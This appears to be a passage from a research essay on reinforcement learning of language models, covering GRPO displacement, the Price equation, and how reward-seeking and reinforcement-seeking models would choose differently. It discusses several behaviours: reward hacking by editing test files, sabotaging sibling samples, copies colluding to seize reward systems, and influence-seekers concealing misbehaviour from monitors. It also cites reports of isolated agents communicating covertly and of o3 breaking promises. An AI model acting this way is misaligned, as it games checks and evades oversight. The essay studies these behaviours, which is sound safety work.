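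*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested single pairs and larger sets of pairs on 64 prompts. A step on one pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. It also made answers similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, but barely changed unrelated answers. When the trainer used many pairs together, steps on one pair affected similar answers in others. The paper suggests that this spillover may cause displacement.

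Deng and colleagues then found the same problem in GRPO. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight answers and kept only the groups that contained both right and wrong answers. They reset the model to its starting parameters before each question, took one GRPO step, and measured how the log probability of the correct answers changed. This log probability fell on a substantial share of questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It barely rose on many questions with two Qwen models, which had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

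To find the cause, Deng and colleagues set all negative update weights to zero. On many of the worst-affected questions, the correct answers then gained several times as much probability. The wrong answers to those questions were often nearly right, or gave the right result in the wrong format. One question asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly, then left out 29 in its final count and got eight instead of nine. GRPO gave every token in that answer the same negative weight, including those in the correct steps it shared with successful answers.

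Dropping the negative weights isn't a good fix. It lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% with ordinary GRPO to 39.8%, and on some questions the correct answers gained less than under GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most lower the probability of correct ones. This raised the average to 41.9%. For a three-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 36.3%. These gains are small, and some of the benchmarks contain few problems. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30, the mathematics model's improvement from 13.3% to 16.7% means it solved one more problem.

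Displacement can be much more damaging when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120 of one run, rewards kept rising while correct answers became steadily less likely. After that, the probability of correct answers dropped sharply, the gradients grew, and training collapsed. In a separate test on the three-billion-parameter model, a single training step from a checkpoint between steps 120 and 140 lowered the probability of correct answers on more than half the questions.

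In search tasks, right and wrong answers look alike because they often begin with the same good query. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers started with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer, and GRPO still penalized those searches. As correct answers became less likely, the model assigned low probabilities to more of its own output, which gave wrong answers larger gradients and made the interference worse.

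All four Qwen models, with three or seven billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO. None collapsed when the researchers added a penalty for making good answers less likely. The penalty applies only when the total probability of an action falls, and only to the tokens responsible. With it, the seven-billion-parameter base model averaged 48.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 35.0% at its best checkpoint before collapse under ordinary GRPO. A weaker version of the penalty only delayed the collapse, from about step 200 to step 220 in one test. These results support the explanation, but a penalty that keeps probabilities from falling might also stabilize training for other reasons.

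Similar gradients don't always prevent learning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients of right and wrong answers to hard problems. At the start of training, they were very similar on all of these problems, including those the model later learned to solve. On the problems it did learn, the gradients of wrong answers gradually came to oppose those of right ones. Interference can therefore also help a right answer, because when K₁₂ is negative, lowering a wrong answer's probability helps raise the right one's.

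### Which traits spread

Because of clipping and interference, neither reward nor update weight fully determines which behaviors become more common. Soubki and colleagues avoid this problem by using ω, the ratio of an answer's probability after the step to its probability before.

Let s be the answer's score on some trait, such as 1 if it agrees with a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's average level after the step equals the average of ω·s over the model's old answers. Since ω averages 1, the change in the trait's level is

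ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The full version has a second term for traits whose score changes even when the answer stays the same, such as a pattern of activity inside the network. That term is zero for traits of the text itself.

The four-letter model shows why the covariance has to be with ω rather than with reward. A and C started equally likely and earned the same reward and update weight, so choosing A had the same covariance with reward as choosing C, −0.0625. But the model drew A twice and C once, so the probability of A fell by 2.5 percentage points and that of C by 1.4. The covariances with ω, −0.025 and −0.014, match these changes.

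In their experiment on suggested answers, Soubki and colleagues trained five groups of models with suggestions that were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a sixth group without suggestions. Each run had 100 steps, with 16 new questions per step. The tests used 512 other questions, each with two versions that suggested different wrong options. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested the other wrong option. A model that ignored suggestions would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1.

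The copying described in the first section developed only when suggestions were right at least 50% of the time. At 10%, 25% and without suggestions, the effect stayed near zero. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right 25% of the time brings no more reward than guessing. At 50%, copying succeeds twice as often as guessing. The Price equation, summed over all 100 steps, matched the measured change in each condition to within 0.033.

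Copying a suggestion would never have earned a reward on the test questions, because every suggestion was wrong. Copying still became more common there, because steps on the training questions also changed the model's probabilities on the test questions. Copying on the test questions was associated with lower reward but higher ω, and the equation correctly tracked the increase in copying.

In a second experiment, researchers tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of training on arithmetic word problems. They froze the layers that computed these features, so the same text always produced the same feature scores. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change was over by steps 3 to 5, although the model's accuracy kept improving. A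 feature's initial correlation with reward thus indicated the direction of its change but not its size. For individual steps, the correlation between the Price estimates and the measured changes was 0.98. However, the estimates can't forecast a step, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after that step.

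## Where a reward-seeker and a reinforcement-seeker would choose differently

A model choosing an answer can't determine how the next training step will change its probabilities, but if it has learned how the training algorithm works, it can try to predict the update weight. Suppose the reinforcement-seeker picks the answer with the highest expected update weight, while a reward-seeker with the same abilities and beliefs picks the one with the highest expected reward.

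If both agents can predict every reward exactly and the siblings' rewards are fixed, they choose the same answer whenever the curve w(r) is strictly rising, because an answer with a reward of 0.9 also gets a larger weight than one with a reward of 0.8. With a step curve, the reinforcement-seeker may be indifferent between two answers when the reward-seeker prefers the one with the higher reward. If the curve falls anywhere, the agents can choose differently even without uncertainty. In the earlier example, the trainer drops groups with a mean above 0.8. With four siblings at 0.76, a reinforcement-seeker capable of a perfect score would choose an answer that scores 0.9 instead, because a perfect score would push the mean above 0.8.

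### Gambles

Often the agents can't predict the reward exactly. For example, a simple program may be sure to pass half of the tests, while a more ambitious design either passes them all or fails to run. The reward-seeker chooses between them by comparing average rewards, but the reinforcement-seeker compares average reinforcement weights, which depend on the shape of the curve relating reward to weight.

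Only a straight line guarantees that the two agree on every gamble. This follows from expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Two measures of value rank all gambles the same way only if one is a rising linear function of the other. To see why, take three rewards a < b < c and choose the probability p so that

p·c + (1 − p)·a = b

The reward-seeker is then indifferent between a sure b and a gamble that pays c with probability p and a otherwise. If the reinforcement-seeker prefers the sure b, we can raise p so slightly that it still does, but the reward-seeker now prefers the gamble, so they disagree. If the reinforcement-seeker prefers the gamble, lowering p slightly also makes them disagree. They can agree on everything only if w(b) = p·w(c) + (1 − p)·w(a) for all such triples, which means the curve is a straight line.

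In GRPO, reinforcement levels off at high rewards, so a reinforcement-seeker would turn down many gambles that offer a small chance of a very high reward. For example, a response might belong to a group of eight in which four of the other responses score 0 and three score 1.

| Choice | Expected reward | Expected GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A 20% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 2 | −0.10 |

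Suppose a model can choose between a certain score of 1 and a gamble with a 20% chance of 10 and an 80% chance of 0, and the other seven answers in its GRPO group scored three 1s and four 0s. The certain 1 gets a weight of 1. In the gamble, a 10 gets a weight of 2.618 and a 0 gets −0.775, for an average of about −0.10. GRPO would therefore discourage the gamble on average, even though it doubles the expected reward. A reward-seeker prefers the gamble whenever the chance of a 10 exceeds 10%, while a reinforcement-seeker needs a chance of about 52%. A larger prize would hardly lower that threshold, because no weight in a group of eight can exceed 2.65.

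Below the siblings' mean, GRPO's curve bends the other way and favors risk. Suppose four siblings score 0.7 and three score 0.9. A guaranteed reward of 0.5 has a weight of −1.89. A 40% chance of 0.9, with 0.2 otherwise, has a slightly lower expected reward of 0.48 but a much higher expected weight of −1.03.

This pattern resembles Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people tend to avoid risk when they are ahead of a reference point and take risks when they are behind it. Under GRPO, the siblings' mean acts as the reference point. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a variant for instructions with several constraints, deliberately imitates prospect theory by passing the update weights through a bounded, asymmetric curve.

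The two agents would disagree strongly only if some rewards were far outside the siblings' range, as with the 10, or if the siblings' scores were close together. With four siblings at 0 and three at 1, GRPO's curve is almost straight between those two scores. A sure 0.5 has a weight of 0.13, and an even gamble between 0 and 1 has an expected weight of 0.11, so the agents would disagree only when the choice was already close.

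A reward-seeker and a reinforcement-seeker can choose differently under best-of-n training, which reinforces only the highest-scoring attempt in a group, even with rewards on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent's attempt is one of eight, and the best of the other seven scores 0.7. The agent can take a sure 0.6 or a gamble that scores 1.0 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. The reward-seeker takes the sure 0.6, because the gamble's expected reward is only 0.3. The reinforcement-seeker takes the gamble, because the trainer would never select the 0.6 but would select the gamble 30% of the time. If the selected attempt gets a weight of 8 and the others get zero, the gamble's expected weight is 2.4.

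A grader can remove the disagreement by scoring the choice instead of its result. Oesterheld (2019) studied an agent whose overseer scores each action by its expected value. With such a grader, choosing the 20% chance of 10 would always earn 2, with a GRPO weight of 1.98, so both agents would choose it. This works only if the grader can estimate the odds.

### Predictions about chance events

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) gives an example of the problem in models trained to predict random yes-or-no outcomes. The model states a probability, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest estimate maximizes this reward on average. All samples in a group are scored against the same outcome.

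A group of two shows what goes wrong. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time, and the sample's one sibling says 70%.

| Stated probability | Expected reward | Expected GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.61 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.76 | 0.40 |

The bolder of two predictions gets the higher reward whenever the event happens. It loses more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when it does, but with two samples, GRPO's weights don't depend on the size of the difference in reward. The bolder prediction therefore gets a weight of 1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%. A prediction of 99% has the same advantage over one of 90%, so the predictions keep moving towards 100%.

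The distortion is less complete in larger groups but goes in the same direction. Once most predictions are well above 50%, the rewards in a group vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. GRPO then divides by a larger standard deviation, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial questions from 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. With GRPO, the model's predictions moved to 99%, the highest allowed, for every category with a rate above one half, and to 1% for every category with a lower rate. Its average calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.005 or less for PPO, leave-one-out and GRPO without the division. Clipping made almost no difference, even with very tight limits.

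They then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other three methods. Accuracy was about the same for all four, because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls.

In the group of two, a reward-seeker that knew the true rate would say 70%, and a reinforcement-seeker would say more. GRPO moved the models towards the reinforcement-seeker's choice. The updates alone explain this change, so the models need not have wanted reinforcement or known anything about the algorithm. The experiment does show that a common training rule can favor an answer with a lower expected reward.

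### Why the two agree on pass/fail rewards

When the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, there is much less room for disagreement. Every gamble then reduces to a single number, the chance of passing. Call this chance u, and let S be the number of siblings that pass. As before, a sample gets the weight b_S if it passes and a_S if it fails. If its result is independent of its siblings' results, its expected weight is

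u·E[b_S] + (1 − u)·E[a_S] = E[a_S] + u·E[b_S − a_S]

E is the average over the possible values of S. These averages don't depend on the sample's answer, so the expected weight is linear in u. If passing has the higher weight on average, the answer most likely to pass is best for both agents.

The slope E[b_S − a_S] is the average gap from Davis and Recht's theorem. Under GRPO with a group of eight, raising the chance of success by ten percentage points adds between 0.18 and 0.26 to the expected weight. The result also holds for rejection sampling and for filters that drop groups that are too easy or too hard. If a filter drops the group whether the sample succeeds or fails, the slope is zero and the reinforcement-seeker is indifferent between the two, but it never has a reason to prefer failure.

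A reward-seeker and a reinforcement-seeker can make the same choice even under a rule that sometimes gives success a lower weight than failure. In the earlier example with groups of three, passing carried a lower weight than failing when exactly one sibling passed, but its average weight was always higher. A reinforcement-seeker that didn't know its siblings' results would therefore try to pass, but if it somehow knew that exactly one had passed, it would try to fail.

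The independence condition matters more. Suppose a prompt can be read in two ways. The grader has a 55% chance of accepting the first reading and a 45% chance of accepting the second, and it uses the same reading for the whole group. Of the seven other responses in the group, three follow the first reading and four are wrong on both.

| Reading the sample follows | Chance of passing | Expected GRPO weight |
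|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 0.55 |
| Second | 45% | 0.76 |

The reward-seeker follows the first reading, which is more likely to pass, while the reinforcement-seeker follows the second, because a pass there would be the only one in the group and would get a weight of 2.65. Subtracting only the mean removes the conflict. Passing then raises a response's weight by 0.875 however many siblings pass, and the first reading has the higher expected weight (0.28 against 0.19).

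This kind of shared uncertainty is probably rare on mathematics problems with one checkable answer. A reward-seeker and a reinforcement-seeker nearly always act alike on such problems, so training hardly favors either one, as long as neither can affect its siblings.

### Uncertainty about the siblings

The agents rarely know what their siblings will score, so in best-of-n a sample's expected weight rises smoothly with its score instead of jumping from zero at the best sibling's score. Suppose the scores of seven siblings are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A sample that scores s beats all of them with probability s⁷, and its expected weight is 8s⁷.

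| Sure score | Chance of winning | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 1.68 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 3.83 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 5.59 |
| 1 | 100% | 8 |

Every increase in reward now helps the reinforcement-seeker, so both agents would make the same choice between any guaranteed rewards. If the best sibling were known to score 0.7, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 would gain the reinforcement-seeker nothing.

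The reward-seeker and the reinforcement-seeker still disagree on gambles, because the chance of winning rises fastest near the top score. A 30% chance of a perfect score wins 30% of the time, ten times as often as a sure 0.6. The reinforcement-seeker would give up that gamble only for a sure score above 0.84, while the reward-seeker would give it up for any sure score above 0.3, the gamble's expected reward.

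Under some rules, uncertainty about a sibling's score removes the disagreement entirely. If there is only one sibling and its score is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, a response with score s beats it with probability s. GRPO's expected weight is then 2s − 1, and DPO's is β(s − q), where q is the chance of winning that the model already implies. Both are linear in s, so the agents agree even on gambles. In general, the expected weight in a pairwise comparison follows the cumulative distribution of the sibling's score, so it is linear only when that score is exactly uniform, which is rare in practice.

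In the prediction task, uncertainty about the outcome didn't help because it affected every sample at once. Here, the smoothing depends on the sibling's score varying independently of the sample's own score.

### Effort past a known pass mark

The pass mark in rejection sampling is fixed, so whether an answer passes doesn't depend on how the other answers to the same prompt score. Suppose the pass mark is 70 out of 100, the model knows this, and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. An answer worth 70 passes half of the time, one worth 75 passes 84% of the time, and one worth 80 passes 98% of the time. A reinforcement-seeker gains almost nothing by improving an answer beyond 80, while a reward-seeker can still gain another 20 points.

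The reinforcement-seeker has no reason to avoid a higher score. If extra work has no downside, it is nearly indifferent, and what it does depends on its other motives or habits. But even a small risk of failing would make it stop. Suppose more work would raise an answer's score from 80 to 95 but has a 5% chance of pushing it over the length limit, which would reduce the score to zero. The reward-seeker continues because the expected reward rises from 80 to about 90, while the reinforcement-seeker stops because the chance of passing falls from 98% to 95%.

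Stopping just above the pass mark would help distinguish a reward-seeker from a reinforcement-seeker only if the grader's score kept rising beyond that mark. With a pass/fail grader, neither would have a reason to continue. Training also puts little pressure on a model that already passes reliably, so it could keep whichever habit it had before.

### Affecting the siblings' rewards

The discussion so far assumes that a sample cannot change the rewards of its siblings, the other attempts at the same prompt. In an appendix to the January 2026 Redwood Research post, Mallen describes a zero-sum seeker, a model that wants its reward to be high relative to its siblings' rewards. Mallen notes that if a sample found a way to sabotage those rewards, GRPO would select for the sabotage.

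Suppose a sample passes along with three of its seven siblings, which gives it a GRPO weight of 1.00. Its weight rises to 1.29 if it makes one of those three fail, 1.73 if it makes two fail, and 2.65 if it makes all three fail. The sample's own reward is 1 in every case, so a reward-seeker has no reason to interfere, but a reinforcement-seeker does. A reinforcement-seeker would even accept a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 if that reduced every sibling's reward to 0, because any positive reward then gets the maximum weight of 2.65.

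PPO's baseline comes from a critic rather than from other attempts at the same prompt, so sabotaging those attempts wouldn't directly lower it. But the critic learns from attempts at similar prompts, and if those score badly, it predicts less reward and later successes get stronger reinforcement. Mallen suggests that training might therefore favor sabotage with PPO too, though the benefit would be less direct.

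Mallen also thinks that zero-sum seekers might be less likely to collude. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this for samples in the same group, because their weights add up to zero and one sample can gain only if others lose. Reward-seekers, by contrast, can all benefit from sharing a trick that fools the grader.

A sample can affect its siblings' rewards without any sabotage when the reward depends on the whole group. For example, some developers give a bonus for answers that differ from the siblings' answers, to keep a model's output varied. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that, with such a reward, subtracting the group mean makes the average update count a sample's effect on its siblings' total reward with a weight of −1/(G − 1), where G is the number of samples in the group. In a group of eight, lowering the siblings' total by seven points counts as much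 as raising the sample's own reward by one. According to the paper, a designer might want this effect to count positively, or not at all, but never negatively.

Suppose a group has two samples. The best answer has a quality of 1, the second-best has 0.5, and each sample gets a bonus of 1 if the two answers differ. The sibling gives the best answer.

| Sample's answer | Own reward | Sibling's reward | Weight (group mean only) |
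|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second-best | 1.5 | 2 | −0.25 |

The reward-seeker gives the second-best answer to collect the bonus. The reinforcement-seeker gives the best answer because the sibling would also collect the bonus, cancelling it out.

The paper tested this on a nine-billion-parameter model with four possible answers, two of which had these qualities. GRPO with groups of two put all the probability on the best answer whether the bonus was 0, 1 or 5. Training without a baseline instead converged to the mix that reward-seekers would reach if each responded to the others. With a bonus of 1, that mix is 75% the best answer and 25% the second-best.

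The effect can defeat the purpose of the reward. Another experiment trained the model to match how people in different countries answered survey questions, with a penalty for giving the same answer as another sample for the same question. With two samples per question, GRPO moved the model towards the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected rule that credits each sample with its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.08.

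With ordinary rewards, sabotage would need some connection between samples that are supposed to run separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, during a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI models, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated through an improvised message board. Some agents with the same task formed teams, and some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. This was an evaluation, so no training step followed. But OpenAI reports that, in rare cases, agents had also learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training reinforced this.

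The agents that METR studied cooperated instead of sabotaging one another. In a GRPO group of eight, a zero-sum seeker with the only working solution would keep it to itself, because sharing it with the other seven would reduce its weight from 2.65 to 0. But many of the cooperating agents had different tasks, so GRPO would not compare their rewards. The incident shows that agents can find a channel to communicate, but it is little evidence of how they would use one if they were rivals.

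### When every sample makes the same choice

Siblings also tend to answer alike without communicating, because they all come from the same model. An agent that reaches an answer by reasoning has reason to expect the other seven to reach it too. If they do, and equal answers get equal rewards, all eight get a GRPO weight of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Philosophers have long studied choices of this kind, such as Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes its standard form. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A highly accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

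Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, so it recommends taking both boxes: the money is already in place, and taking both always adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one should expect on learning that the agent took it. It recommends taking only the closed box, because agents who do so usually find a million dollars. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such problems to having several approximate copies of oneself in the world, and mentions the proposal that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its own control. Siblings in a training group nearly fit this description.

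For a sample in a group of eight, the GRPO weights in the two extreme cases are:

| | All siblings right | All siblings wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sample right | 0 | 2.65 |
| Sample wrong | −2.65 | 0 |

A causal reinforcement-seeker takes the answers of its siblings, the other seven samples, as given. It answers correctly because the right answer gets a higher weight whether the siblings are right or wrong. An evidential reinforcement-seeker that expects its siblings to match its choice compares only the cases where all eight samples are right or all eight are wrong. Its weight is zero in both, so it is indifferent between right and wrong answers. Randomizing doesn't help, because if all eight samples follow the same policy, their average weight is zero whatever the policy is. With ordinary rewards, a reward-seeker doesn't have this problem, because a correct answer gets a reward of 1 regardless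 of the siblings' answers.

Suppose each sibling copies the sample's choice with probability c and otherwise answers independently. If the trainer subtracts only the mean, this copying multiplies the expected weight of every choice by 1 − c. As long as c is below 1, the ranking stays the same, so even an evidential agent choosing a single answer prefers the right one instead of being indifferent.

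The trainer can also break the tie between all-correct and all-wrong groups by adding artificial samples with a reward of zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes the effect of these samples on groups whose answers are all correct. Adding one to a group of eight gives each correct answer a weight of 1/3 instead of zero. An evidential reinforcement-seeker would then prefer a group of correct answers to a group of wrong ones.

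Rejection sampling gives a different result because it has no negative weights. The average weight per sample is 1 if any sample in the group passes and 0 otherwise. An evidential agent choosing a success rate p for all eight samples would therefore maximize the chance that at least one passes, 1 − (1 − p)⁸. At p = 50%, that chance is already 99.6%, so the agent would gain almost nothing by becoming fully reliable. A causal agent would still try to pass every time.

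Training can favor either way of reasoning, depending on how the algorithm assigns credit. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied algorithms that estimate the value of each action and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns an average reward of 10, and always taking both earns 5. But for any fixed habit, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. The algorithm compares actions while its habits stay nearly the same, so if it keeps exploring and eventually settles, it settles on taking both.

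More generally, Bell and colleagues prove that such an algorithm can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one in which every action taken is the best available to an agent following that policy. For an agent playing against copies of itself, this means a Nash equilibrium, where no copy can gain by changing its choice alone. In the table above, always answering right is ratifiable, but always answering wrong is not, because a lone right answer would get 2.65. They contrast this with algorithms that assign values to whole policies, which earlier work found to reach the evidential optimum. If the value were the GRPO weight, an algorithm of this second kind would have nothing to learn from, because every policy averages zero.

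Bell and colleagues leave open what happens with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* partly answers this by treating training with a group baseline as a game between copies of the model that share parameters. It proves that the average update is zero only at symmetric equilibria of that game. GRPO therefore tends to shape a model to choose each response as if the others in its group were fixed, as a causal reasoner would.

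Mallen likewise writes that, in theory, reinforcement learning selects for causal decision theory, but doubts that this would reliably prevent copies from cooperating. Suppose a separate copy of the model chose each action in an episode, and some copies gained control of the reward system with help from the others. They would have no causal reason to repay that help. But they would give up almost nothing by repaying it, so even slight regard for the other copies could make them cooperate.

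## What trained models have been shown to seek

The previous section covered the choices of models that already aim at reward or at reinforcement. Whether training produces such models is a separate question. Researchers have mostly tested the simpler question of whether a trained model does what its grader scores highly when the developers want something else.

### Mallen's three kinds of seeker

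In a January 2026 post from Redwood Research, Mallen treats reward-seeking as one of a family of aims. Mallen calls a model a fitness-seeker if it wants training to select it, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection, such as a high score. Mallen finds these aims plausible because each is a single goal that applies in every training task. A schemer is a model that performs well only to further its own long-term plans. Its goal also applies in every task, but it has to work out each time that performing well serves those plans. This extra reasoning never changes what the model does in training, so it might fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

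As the first section explained, models that seek reward on the episode and models that seek return on the current action behave alike when a single reward comes at the end of the episode, but they can behave differently when the trainer scores actions separately.

Suppose an agent takes two actions, and the trainer reinforces each one only by its own score. The agent can start with groundwork, which scores 0.5 and lets the second action score 1, or with a shortcut, which scores 0.7 but limits the second action to 0.2. The total score is 1.5 with the groundwork and 0.9 with the shortcut, so a model that seeks reward over the whole episode does the groundwork. A model that seeks reward only for the current action takes the shortcut, which training reinforces more. Separate rewards don't always cause this conflict. Mallen notes that with ordinary discounting, each action's return includes later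 rewards, and leaving later choices to the actions that follow doesn't reduce an early action's return.

An influence-seeker differs from both when a high reward would lead developers to remove the model. Mallen proposes to look for this difference with *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own parameters and training inside an isolated environment, then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current episode would do so, even if it understood that the developers would then not use it. An influence-seeker would hold back, because setting its reward to the maximum would end its influence. The test works only if the model believes the offer, because a model that expects developers to interrupt it and train the behavior away has reason to hold back regardless of what it wants.

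Mallen mainly worries about what developers do after a test catches something. If they keep training until the tests find nothing, they may remove the reward-seekers they can detect and end up with influence-seekers, or with reward-seekers that have learned to distrust the tests. When monitoring other copies of itself, a reward-seeker would report misbehavior if it expected a reward for reporting, while an influence-seeker might keep quiet because a report could lead developers to withdraw every copy.

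Of the models Mallen describes, the closest to a reinforcement-seeker is one that seeks a high value for the reward figure that the training step uses. It would use a bug to overwrite that figure even if the logged score stayed low. But the figure is normalized afterward, so even this model could pass up the answer with the largest update weight. Mallen considers all these cases idealized and expects real models to have mixed motives.

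### Turner's objection and the replies

Turner doubts that training produces models that mainly seek reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as a model that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

A common argument for expecting trained models to seek reward is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects just as much as earning reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on as many genes as possible.

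Turner also asks how a model would start to aim for reward. Training can strengthen reasoning about reward only if the model already reasons that way. Turner sees no more reason for the trash-collecting robot from the first section to think about reward early on than about the blue walls of the room it works in. By the time it learns that a button controls its reward, it already cares about trash. It then has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button and put away less trash.

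This part of the argument is weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and training before reinforcement learning begins. A model can therefore start reinforcement learning with some tendency to reason about its grader, and the training can strengthen that tendency. Turner acknowledged that the essay had not analyzed the effect of pretraining. Turner also conceded that training on a broad range of tasks could reinforce the same reward-based reasoning across many of them, while habits specific to one task would be reinforced only on that task.

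The disagreement is partly about which aims count as seeking reward. Mallen includes aiming for a good score from the reward model or aiming to do well by the training criteria. A model with either aim need not value a number in the computer's memory, and it might never try to seize the button in Turner's example.

Turner does not accept reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend, as evidence that the model is trying to get reward. If a model once got reward by hardcoding the expected answers to a program's tests, training may have strengthened that habit without making the model care about reward. Meinke pointed out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that reward hacking and reward seeking can occur separately. An agent that learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that considers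 hardcoding the answers, but solves the problem properly because it thinks a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward without hacking. To settle the dispute, researchers have to change what a model thinks its grader wants and see whether its behavior changes too, because a count of hacks would not show whether the model is seeking reward.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran such an experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They mainly studied o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, without safety training.

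The researchers taught the model what the grader wants by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, memos and textbooks, about 4,600 documents for each set of claims. Telling the model in its prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. The documents described what graders reward but did not show models acting on it, so that the model couldn't simply copy the behavior.

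In early trials, models that learned one party's preference generalized it to other parties. The researchers therefore taught each copy of the model two opposing preferences. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

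The team used three such choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. They used a separate copy for each combination of party pair, style choice and direction, for a total of 36 copies per checkpoint, and tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party opposed it. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This contrast helps rule out that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened all the gaps. The trend was clearest on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, and weaker and less consistent on two of the other evaluations.

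The promise task also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. Before the test, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
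|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers usually compare log odds rather than percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. By that measure, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so most of the gap came from the other copy, which became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. Both early copies broke fewer promises after reading the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The late checkpoint also showed the larger gap in a second test, which measured whether the model would falsify regulatory reports.

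### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that version's training than to the method, partly because the original model already favored the grader.

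Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained to hack coding tests, which they did by editing the test files. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so these models seem to have learned something broader than that one method.

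The o3 results come from a single training run, and the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on millions of words of false claims might also change a model in unintended ways. Still, the growing gap is good evidence that this run made the model more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted.

The experiment does not show whether the model was seeking reward or reinforcement. The documents taught models which answers would score higher, but not how the trainer would use the scores. A model seeking reinforcement would also write comprehensions after reading them, because it would expect a higher score to bring a larger update weight. The experiment can only distinguish following the grader from following users or developers.

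The test with contrasting documents cannot identify an influence-seeker either, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a common first reaction to o3's reasoning was that the findings were less concerning because the model was just seeking reward on the episode. That conclusion requires evidence about why the model followed its grader, which the contrasting documents don't provide.

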